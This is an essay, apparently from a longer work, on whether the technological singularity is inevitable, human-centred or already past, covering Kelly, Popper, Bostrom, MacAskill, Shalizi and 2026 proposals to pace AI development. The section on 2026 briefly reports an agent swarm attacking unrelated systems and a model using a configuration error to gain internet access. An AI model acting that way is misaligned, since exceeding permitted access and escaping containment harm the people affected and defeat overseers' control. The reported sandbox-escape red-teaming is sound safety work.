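In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, who helped to found *Wired* magazine, calls the whole interconnected system of technology the "technium" and argues that it now largely drives itself. Each invention creates needs that only other inventions can meet, as cars created a need for filling stations, traffic lights and crash tests. Kelly thinks physics and earlier inventions fix the broad order in which technologies appear, so any civilisation that masters electricity will eventually have telephones. He also thinks bans mostly delay technologies.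 But he says people can still choose the details, including who owns a technology and what rules govern it.

Kelly's view is therefore much less fatalistic than his title suggests. Part of the mechanism he describes is real, since a city that has grown up around cars can't easily give them up. But the people who planned that city had more options than its residents do now, so the mechanism makes early decisions more important. The broad sequence also varies more than he allows. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but had no carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

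### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked this way of thinking in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He distinguished a law, which holds wherever its conditions are met, from a trend, which is a fact about a particular place and time. Gravity is a law, whereas population growth is a trend that lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. Popper used population growth to show that a trend which had persisted for thousands of years could change within a decade. The growth rate of the world's population stopped rising a few years later.

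By this standard, Kurzweil has described a trend. He could turn it into a law by stating every condition under which it holds, but one of those conditions would be continued spending on computers, which no law guarantees.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history. History depends heavily on what people know, and nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, because anyone who could work out today what will be discovered in 2040 would already have made the discovery. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on such discoveries.

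Popper's argument is sound for the content of a discovery but much weaker for its date. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its organisers didn't know the sequence they were looking for, but they expected to finish within 15 years and did so in 2003. Forecasts like this work when most of the remaining steps are known, and fail when someone still needs to have a new idea. The argument therefore counts against anyone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive by a given year, unless building it needs no new ideas, and counts equally against anyone who is certain that superintelligence will never arrive.

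### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law shows how a trend can depend on people expecting it to continue. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and neither rate followed from a law of physics.

Making a new generation of chips takes new lenses, chemicals, machines and design software, most of which come from separate companies. If one supplier is late, the others have wasted their money. From the early 1990s the American chip industry therefore published shared roadmaps, and companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. The roadmaps gave target sizes for components up to 15 years ahead and listed the problems that had to be solved in time. A chipmaker that aimed lower expected to lose customers, and one that aimed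 much higher could not have bought the equipment it needed. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

However, coordination couldn't keep processor clock speeds rising quickly after the mid-2000s, because faster chips ran too hot. We also can't observe how fast chips would have improved without the roadmaps, and competition alone might have produced similar progress. So Moore's law is good evidence that human decisions affect the speed of technology, but weak evidence of how much.

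### Reactors and embryos

Nuclear power is a clearer case, because similar countries made opposite choices. Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in November 1978 its voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch it on. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. The French government decided on a huge building programme in 1974, and by 1990 reactors supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. All four countries had access to the same physics and similar engineers, so their different paths are strong evidence that societies can change technology's direction.

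Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%, partly because of deliberate restraint, but also because reactors went far over budget and gas was cheap. Nobody prevented nuclear power from being developed. Other countries had been running power reactors for more than 20 years when Austrians voted.

Restraint on editing the genes of human embryos began much earlier in the technology's development. Changes to an embryo can pass to all of that person's descendants. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly allowed it.

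Even so, the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in China, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The technique therefore existed, at least in a crude form, but no industry followed. By 2025 no other researcher had publicly claimed the birth of a gene-edited baby, although some American start-ups had begun raising money for embryo-editing research.

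Most countries have given up little by not editing embryos. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have embryos screened instead, and no army gains anything from being first. Governments and companies expect far more money and military power from advanced AI, so a ban on it would face much stronger pressure. Germline editing shows that nearly all countries can hold back from a feasible technology for years, but not that they would do so if it meant giving up a lot.

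### Will everything possible arrive?

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide, unless development efforts "effectively cease".

The conjecture gives no date, and it doesn't apply if civilisation collapses or research ends. It is still a strong claim, because a permanent ban on one important capability would refute it if research continued everywhere else. Bostrom still recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones in the meantime, which makes sense only if societies can change both the speed and the direction of technology.

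The reasoning behind eventual arrival is that a ban has to succeed every year, while somebody has to break it only once. If the chance of a breach is $p$ each year, the chance that the ban survives $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ of a breach stays at 1% a year, a ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If $p$ starts at 1% but halves every 50 years, for example because monitoring improves, the ban has about a 48% chance of lasting forever. So arrival is inevitable only if bans don't become steadily easier to enforce. For AI, cheaper chips and more efficient training methods make breaches more likely, but a few very large data centres are easier to monitor than thousands of small laboratories. Nobody knows which effect would be larger over a century.

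### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It did not ask for a halt. One signatory added that pacing implemented badly could make things worse.

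Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster. He was also worried about an incident in July, when a swarm of agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making their systems safer. He believed a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to show how dangerous ones behave.

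President Donald Trump rejected the idea. He said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win. China also dismissed the campaign, calling it a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. These reactions show that coordination is hard, but Trump could have decided otherwise, so his refusal doesn't show that a slowdown was impossible.

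Some slowing happened anyway when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI used teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. That hardly affects the date of a singularity, but OpenAI also changed how it trains its models, for instance by blocking their access to the internet.

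Anthropic made a longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on advanced AI and described what the company would do without one. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident forced the decision. The delay is at least six weeks, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will partly offset it.

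How much time the world gains from such a delay depends on how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals. If it is two months ahead and waits six weeks, the most advanced model arrives six weeks late. If it is only two weeks ahead, a rival gets there first and the world gains two weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These short leads also limit the delay any company can achieve alone. A president or a legislature can delay all American companies at once, but only their lead over China then counts as time gained.

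Amodei also proposed a recurring delay. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after large advances, which regulators could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a 75-day wait added 75 days to the development of each generation of models, the tenth would arrive about two years late. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models.

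A compulsory wait would matter more if generations became very short, as they would in hyperbolic growth. If every generation had to last at least 60 days, at most six would fit into a year. If each brought only a limited improvement, growth could not reach infinity by any fixed date. It could still be very fast, since six doublings a year would multiply capabilities by 64. Companies might also avoid the wait by splitting a large advance into many small ones.

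No such law existed by early December. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei had compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The US government had taken some small steps since September, however. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House late that month and met officials again on 3 December. According to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These promises cover safety controls but do not limit the speed of AI development. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November elections made legislation more likely.

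Any limit on speed would also need outsiders who could check it. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the promise in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but finds that the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

### Can anyone prevent superintelligence?

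Nearly all of these measures would change only how fast and how safely AI develops. Amodei rejects the idea of preventing its arrival. In January he described humanity's coming passage as "both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also insists that the risks depend on what people choose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, however, states that recursive self-improvement, which many expect to produce a singularity, "is not inevitable".

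Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he objects to an indefinite pause because it is infeasible or because it is undesirable. If Amodei would want such a pause provided every relevant country and company joined it, the obstacle is a lack of agreement, which treaties and laws sometimes overcome. Otherwise, superintelligence will arrive partly because people like him want it to.

OpenAI came closer to considering prevention. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of AI progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve.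 OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. However, a model's perplexity depends on the text used to test it, and two models with similar scores can differ greatly in how well they plan or deceive.

OpenAI's declaration is also conditional, and for now OpenAI decides whether the condition is met. Even if it refused to build superintelligence, another company could build it. Preventing superintelligence would require every organisation able to build it to refuse for as long as the technology remained possible.

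Belief in inevitability may make restraint harder, much as belief in Moore's law helped to keep chips improving. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence whatever happens has little reason to hold back, and its rivals can reason the same way. If they all go ahead, the result will look inevitable, even if each would have stopped had the others agreed to stop too.

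## Does the idea of the singularity put humans at the centre?

Anthropocentrism means treating human beings as the centre, the measure or the goal of whatever one describes. People who forecast a singularity can be accused of it on four grounds. They tend to place the singularity in their own century, and they measure machines against human minds. Many define it by what people can foresee, and nearly all treat people as its makers. A writer can do one of these things without doing the others. For example, von Foerster and his colleagues put their doomsday within a lifetime of their own paper but made no comparisons of intelligence.

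### The narrator's own century

In the third century BC, the philosopher Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals at once, because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Li Si had a better case than most, since the king later unified China, but he was probably still exaggerating. The philosopher William MacAskill quotes him in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) to show how easily people overrate the events around them.

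Chaisson makes the same complaint from the perspective of the history of the universe. He uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, such as the first stars and galaxies, the emergence of life, multicellular organisms, and language. He thinks the coming one is "neither more nor less significant" than many of these, and that nothing about it is abnormal except perhaps the damage to human egos.

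Chaisson's data don't show that the milestones are equally significant. Energy rate density is the power that flows through each gram of a system, which doesn't measure how much an event matters. If an event's significance is how much later history depends on it, the origin of life outranks anything machines will ever do, because without it there would be no machines. If significance means speed of change, recent culture comes first on his own graphs. Chaisson admits that his views on purpose and progress in the universe are little more than "squishy opinions", and the equality of the milestones seems to be another. Still, he shifts the burden of proof to anyone who ranks the next milestone above all the others, since they need a measure that gives this result.

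MacAskill starts from a remark by the philosopher Derek Parfit, "We live during the hinge of history". He makes it precise by defining the influentialness of a time as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort then. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everybody who will ever live. If $n$ people ever live, the chance of being among the $m$ most influential is $m/n$. With a hundred trillion people still to come, a low estimate if humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

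Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, that factor is around 3. MacAskill also finds the claim fishy. Just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order most likely wasn't shuffled, people who conclude that they live at the most important time ever have most likely made a mistake in their reasoning.

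However, ordinary observation can overcome enormous odds. About a hundred billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion are still to come, the chance that a person picked at random is among the first hundred billion is only 1 in 10 trillion, yet we certainly are among them. MacAskill accepts this, and thinks that living on a single planet should count heavily in favour of our being influential, partly because civilisation is still small and today's resources make up a large share of it. So the question is how closely influence depends on the features that make our time unusual.

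Economic growth is the oddest of these features. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

The Milky Way probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, and we could not reach another galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth at this rate can therefore continue for at most about 82 more centuries, unless long collapses interrupt it. Karnofsky concludes that ours is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. For comparison, our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and the Earth may stay habitable for ten million more.

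The argument from the limit on growth requires only today's growth rate and a count of atoms, not ancient data. This gives it an advantage over lists of milestones, which may reflect what people remember. Karnofsky points out that 553 of the 654 pages in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science cover the years after 1500, although its coverage starts 4 million years ago, and he concedes that such books may favour the recent past.

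In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky addresses some readers' objection that creativity might keep improving life without using more matter. That could raise the limit on growth, but if the population stayed the same, the average person would have to become $10^{70}$ times better off, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

Growth in energy use has a much nearer limit. Chaisson calculates that if the use of non-renewable energy keeps rising by 2% a year, waste heat alone will warm the Earth's surface by 3°C in about 280 years, even if no greenhouse gases escape. By then, energy use will have doubled eight times, from 19 terawatts to about 4,800, or 4% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. But MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about half in 20 years without using more energy, so the heat limit doesn't determine when economic growth must end.

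MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument against his own position. He writes that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to the ten-thousand-year period we live in. The limits to growth make this period unusual but don't single out any century within it, so spreading the 10% evenly gives each century 0.1%. That is ten thousand times the starting chance of about 1 in 10 million for any one century of the Earth's habitable future, but the present century is still probably not the most influential.

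If growth accelerated further, one century would stand out. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach Karnofsky's ceiling in about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, in about 20. But nobody can use this to argue for a singularity this century, because it assumes the acceleration that is in dispute.

MacAskill's argument also does not apply to many kinds of singularity. Technology could change faster than ever before while nobody had much power to affect the outcome, and such a period would not be influential in his sense. He mainly disputes the idea that whoever controls the first superintelligence could fix the values of civilisation for good. He objects that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done better to leave his money to us, and by the same reasoning we should leave ours to people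 who know more. This reasoning works only as long as nobody fixes civilisation's values first, because after that the greater wisdom of later generations would make no difference.

### One ladder with humans on a rung

The phrase "human-level AI" suggests a single ladder of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence above them. Kevin Kelly argues against this ranking in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He notes that nobody has a measurement that would rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly imagines a huge space of possible minds with the human kind in a corner, and he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He expects many artificial minds to beat people at some things but none to beat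 them at everything, because he thinks a general-purpose design always does each job worse than a specialised one.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies that intelligence can have many dimensions and one mind can still surpass others on all of them. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and judgement, and every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than an ordinary person because he is better at each of those skills.

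A simple model shows how much Kelly gets right. Suppose that intelligence consists of $n$ independent abilities and that each of two minds is equally likely to be the better at any one of them. The chance that one mind wins on all $n$ is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen animals is better at all of them would be one half with two abilities and 1 in 512 with ten. Most pairs would then have no order, as Kelly claims. But engineers don't pick machines at random, and they can keep improving a system at whatever people still do better. Whether they will run out of such things depends on engineering, and can't be worked out from the shape of the space of abilities.

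If the Princeton CITP post is right, machines will pass people gradually, in one ability after another. Anyone dating the singularity must then choose between the first ability, which calculators took over long ago, and the last, which may take much longer. A reader commenting on the post raises another difficulty. People agree on which skills make a good centre fielder but not on which abilities make up intelligence, and any list they draw up will probably favour what people are good at.

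Kelly shows some of the human-centred thinking he criticises when he asks what evidence there is that human intelligence isn't already the maximum. The question is fair, but it would be surprising if a mind in one corner of a vast space of possible minds were also the most intelligent one possible.

The philosopher of design Benjamin Bratton (2015), in a chapter of *Alleys of Your Mind*, traces the habit of judging machine intelligence by human standards to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing adapted a parlour game in which a hidden man and woman each try to convince a questioner that they are the woman. He proposed that if a computer could pass as a person in such a game, people might as well call it intelligent. Bratton calls this "a reasonable point of departure but not a reasonable conclusion", since human intelligence was the kind that people knew. He finds vanity in people's fears about AI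 as well as their hopes, because a machine that wanted to exterminate humanity would still care about humanity, and he suggests that one that didn't notice us at all might be worse.

A critic in boundary 2 saw such talk of alien minds as a way of coping with AI's failure by conventional standards. That suspicion was more plausible in 2015 than it is now that AI systems succeed by those standards.

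Intelligence can also be scored without mentioning people. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to score an agent $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. The score covers every computable task, and simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate $K$ in general. Its value also depends on the programming language, which somebody has to choose, but that choice has nothing to do with being human.

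Definitions based on effects in the world, such as Muehlhauser and Salamon's capacity to steer the future, also avoid the ladder, but they can fail to separate a mind's intelligence from its equipment. Kelly mocks the belief that thought alone produces progress as "thinkism", since no amount of thinking will reveal how cells age without many experiments. A mediocre mind with a thousand laboratories might therefore change the world more than a brilliant one with none. Muehlhauser and Salamon partly address this problem by requiring the agent to use its resources efficiently.

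In practice, humans still serve as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places machine intelligence on a continuum that ends in a theoretical ideal called Universal AI, but it describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This comparison seems harmless, since engineers also rate engines in horsepower without thinking that engines exist for horses. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further and looks for the explosion in societies of people and machines instead of in any single mind. Because humans are part of such a society, there is no human level for it to pass.

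The human threshold also has one justification that doesn't depend on vanity. Good's explosion starts when machines become better at designing machines than the existing designers, and the best designers are currently people. If another species had built the first computers, the threshold would be that species' design ability.

### Whose horizon?

A prediction horizon exists only for somebody who makes predictions. Science 2.0's *Singularity* rejects both this horizon and the idea of a literal infinity. It calls the claim that computing speed will become infinite bad science, because every instrument gives a finite reading and so nobody could verify an infinite value. It rejects the horizon because intelligence evolves together with its surroundings. Robots already build robots better than people can, and the rest of the world has changed along with them without anything magically unpredictable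 happening.

The objection to infinity and Szabo's argument from physics are both right, but they affect few definitions. The objection to the horizon depends on the environment keeping up with AI. Factories, laws and schools took decades to adjust to earlier machines. If AI systems improved greatly within weeks, people would lag behind too, and their forecasts would get worse.

Science 2.0 allows one anomaly. A sufficiently rational global system that wanted to minimise suffering might decide to switch itself off, which would explain why astronomers have found no trace of advanced civilisations elsewhere. This is a very specific forecast about minds more rational than ours, and it depends on all of them having the same ethical aim.

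A horizon that depends on the observer can still be real. According to general relativity, someone who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon, while a distant observer never sees the crossing happen. Similarly, people who lived through a singularity might find each year only a little stranger than the last, though nobody beforehand could have described where they would end up. The two groups would date the singularity differently, and neither would be wrong.

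Vinge's comparison between humans and other animals helps to answer the charge of anthropocentrism, because humans appear on both sides of it. Humans can't foresee what superhuman minds will do, just as chimpanzees couldn't have foreseen human cities. A horizon of this kind exists between any two minds of very different ability, whether or not either is human.

The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker as evidence that our own forecasts will fail. Chimpanzees never had a model of the next century, so the arrival of humans can't have proved one wrong. People have such models, and they can often follow each step of a proof they could never have found. The actions of a superhuman mind might surprise us but still make sense once somebody explained them.

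### Makers of something that may not need them

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. This gives humans a grand role, but one that ends once they have built the machine. One could object that this overstates their importance, because they may be only a brief stage in a process that began long before them and will continue without them. One could also object that describing events as a process hides who is responsible for them.

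Chaisson is open to both complaints, because he treats people as necessary to the growth of machines but unable to stop it. He insists that humanity is part of nature and not above it, yet he says that nature without technological beings could not have built our machines. When he asks whether people should halt the growth of machines to preserve their humanity, he answers that "we should not and could not", given the natural rise of his curves.

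That combination is hard to defend. A curve records what people have done, and its shape doesn't mean they have to continue. Chaisson himself writes that cars improved because manufacturers kept trying new features and dropped those that failed, and he denies that cars had any tendency to improve by themselves. American cars' power per unit of weight rose about 50% between 1978 and 2004, but only because companies built faster cars and people bought them. He also says that evolution is unpredictable, which is hard to reconcile with certainty that nobody could stop it.

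The best reply to the charge that the idea puts humans at the centre is that who built computers is a question of fact. As far as anybody knows, only people have built them, and saying so doesn't make people the purpose of the universe. Biologists credit bacteria with filling the air with oxygen, which made animals possible, without supposing that the history of life was about bacteria.

Starting the process doesn't mean that humans would design what follows, either. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that can make a greater mind, "but no more", and another that can make a greater mind which then makes a greater one still. Humanity could turn out to be either. If machines began to improve themselves recursively, later machines would owe their design to earlier machines and little of it to humans, much as animals today owe little to the particular bacteria that first released oxygen.

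### When a human-centred concept is a mistake

Visible light is the radiation that human eyes can detect, with wavelengths from about 380 to 750 nanometres. The range would be different if it were based on the eyes of bees, which see ultraviolet. The concept is entirely human-centred. This is not a problem, provided it isn't taken to mean that the laws of physics change at 750 nanometres.

A break with earlier human experience is a concept of the same sort. People may reasonably want to know when their lives will change beyond recognition, even if the date has no significance beyond humanity. They go wrong when they treat a boundary defined by human experience as one that exists independently of humans, for example by concluding that the history of the universe has been leading up to their century. Chaisson's verdict is therefore compatible with a human-centred singularity. The arrival of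 superintelligence could be one milestone among many in the history of the universe and also the most important event that ever happens to people.

Some writers date the singularity to the industrial revolution, which looks more modest because the decisive moment no longer falls in their own lifetime, but the change of date is tiny on Chaisson's scale. If the 14 billion years since the Big Bang were compressed into one year, 1800 and 2045 would be about half a second apart.

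The earlier date, the industrial revolution, has two advantages. First, Karnofsky notes that sustained growth of a few per cent a year is only a couple of hundred years old, so the industrial revolution roughly marks the start of an unusual period. It is much easier to show that a rare period began then than that its climax falls in our own time. Second, we can see that steam power changed how people lived without having to rank minds.

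In other respects the industrial date is more human-centred than the later ones. The evidence for it consists of human incomes, populations and ways of life, and the forecasts that failed were made by people in 1700. Humans also designed all the machines involved. A singularity in 1800 may even have centred on only part of humanity, since industrial growth had barely begun outside Britain and a few of its neighbours, and most of the world's people still farmed much as their grandparents had.

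## Did the singularity happen in the past?

Some writers think the singularity is already over. Most of them date it to the industrial revolution, but others choose the early twentieth century, the first message on the internet, the start of farming or even the origin of language. The industrial revolution fits definitions based on how people live, but not those that require superintelligence. The best-known version of the argument ends the singularity in 1918, which seems too early, because most of the growth in the world's income per person came later.

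### Shalizi's six criteria

The statistician Cosma Shalizi made the case in a very short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). (In relativity, our past light cone contains every event that could have affected us by now.) He identified the singularity with the industrial revolution and wrote that it "was over by the close of 1918". He then listed six things that people expect of a singularity and wrote "Check" after each:

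- Technology grows exponentially but unpredictably, so that even geniuses fail to extrapolate it far ahead.
- Human life changes massively and bewilderingly, including people's minds, their societies and their natural surroundings.
- The old limits of space and time disappear.
- People embrace the fusion of humans and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control appear. For Shalizi, these are the market system and modern bureaucracies.
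- These systems have a relentless drive to expand.

Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion" and gave almost no examples, but most of the items are easy to illustrate. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would always keep most people near subsistence. A chart in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, suggests that this described the past well. Before the eighteenth century, English wages rose when plague cut the population and fell when it recovered. Industrial machinery broke the link, and eventually wages and population rose together. Malthus's whole model stopped working soon after he published it, which makes him a better example of a prediction horizon than Szabo's people of the 1440s, who failed to foresee mass literacy.

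As for space and time, news normally took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship until the first lasting telegraph cable opened in 1866, after which it took minutes. The fourth item is weaker. The Italian poet Filippo Marinetti, who founded the Futurist movement in 1909, looked forward to people merging with motors, but few others did. Most factory workers who had to keep pace with a machine hadn't embraced the idea of merging with it.

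Shalizi doesn't explain why he chose 1918. Historians usually end the "long nineteenth century" in 1914, but he apparently extended it to include the First World War. He suggests why science fiction still puts the singularity in the future by alluding to Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk, meaning that people understand an age only as it ends. This could explain why people overlooked a past singularity, but it isn't evidence that one happened.

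### Markets and bureaucracies

Shalizi's fifth item later became the centre of the argument. By 2023, people who worried about AI were sharing a cartoon of a language model as a shoggoth wearing a smiling mask. In H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, shoggoths are shapeless monsters, servants that rebel against their makers. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) replied in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for *The Economist*, that markets, bureaucracies and even democracy are such monsters, and that people have lived among them for centuries.

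*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) explains at greater length how these systems work, using the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that prices summarise knowledge that no single person has. For example, if a flood closes a lithium mine, the price of lithium rises and battery makers use less of it, without needing to know about the flood. Officials summarise the world with categories instead. A tax office can't learn everything about every farm, so it records only a few facts, such as acreage.

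In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries "coarse-grainings" and note that monkeys use them too. Macaques exchange signals of submission, so a troop can keep rough track of who would win a fight without remembering every past fight. This works for a few dozen animals that know each other, but people in modern societies have to deal with millions of strangers. On this view, language models are a new way to summarise what people have written.

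Summaries leave out things that matter a great deal to particular people. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economic historian DeLong (2025) lists some of the results, including the bureaucratic machinery of the Holocaust and the US military's use of body counts to measure success in Vietnam, both of which came after 1918.

Bureaucracy is also far older than the industrial revolution. Farrell and Shalizi themselves call it "ancient", and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. The nineteenth-century change was in the scale of bureaucracies and markets. To date a singularity by that change, we would need to know how large they had to become, and Shalizi's post doesn't give a threshold.

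Neither Farrell nor Shalizi claims that these systems are minds. Shalizi wrote that they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", and Farrell wrote that none can make choices of its own. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi adds that markets and states "actually run on human beings", whereas language models only take in what people have produced. This dependence on people matters for an intelligence explosion. A ministry can solve problems that none of its officials could solve alone, but it works no faster than they can read, talk and sign forms. Reorganising it doesn't give them better brains.

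DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, supports Shalizi's date for a different reason. Before 1800, he argues, economies changed so little in a century that historians could treat them as the background to events. Since about 1750, economic change has increasingly driven events. DeLong divides the transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010. When he republished the post, however, he added an introduction dating the "real singularity" to between 1776 and 1914.

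He also thought the transformation was incomplete. He estimated that in 2013 at least a quarter of the world's people lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and that only 10% lived in countries with an average income above \$20,000 a year.

### The lifetimes that saw the most change

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson argued that the singularity happened during his mother's lifetime. She grew up in a small Kentucky town, and her family travelled to the nearest city once a year, overnight by steamboat. Before she died, she heard the singer Enrico Caruso on a record, listened to President Roosevelt live on the radio, flew to New York in three hours and took a phone call from her daughter in Thailand. Bisson thought the curve of change began to rise 500 years ago, shot up around 1900 and has since flattened into an S. He saw later inventions, such as the iPod, as refinements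 of earlier ones, such as the wind-up gramophone.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, similarly compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, mainly in computing and birth control.

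The comparison favours his grandmother, because she had about 80 years to see changes and he had had only 52. It also depends on which inventions we count. One reader replied with a long list of changes since 1957, from pocket calculators to MRI scanners. Another joked that the timeline printed with the article showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer.

Child mortality is a fairer test than a list of inventions, but it cannot fall below zero. An 80% fall from 200 deaths per 1,000 children to 40 saves 160 lives, while a further 80% fall saves only 32. In Germany, where Nordmann worked, infant mortality fell by about 90%, from about 34 per 1,000 births in 1960 to under 4 in 2008. In percentage terms, medicine therefore made at least as much progress in his lifetime as in his grandmother's, although it saved far fewer children per thousand.

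Bisson's idea of refinement has a similar problem. If the airliner was already present in the Wright brothers' aeroplane, then the aeroplane was already present in the glider and the petrol engine. His prediction that computers would never tell us anything we hadn't told them to has also failed, because AI systems now find proofs that nobody gave them.

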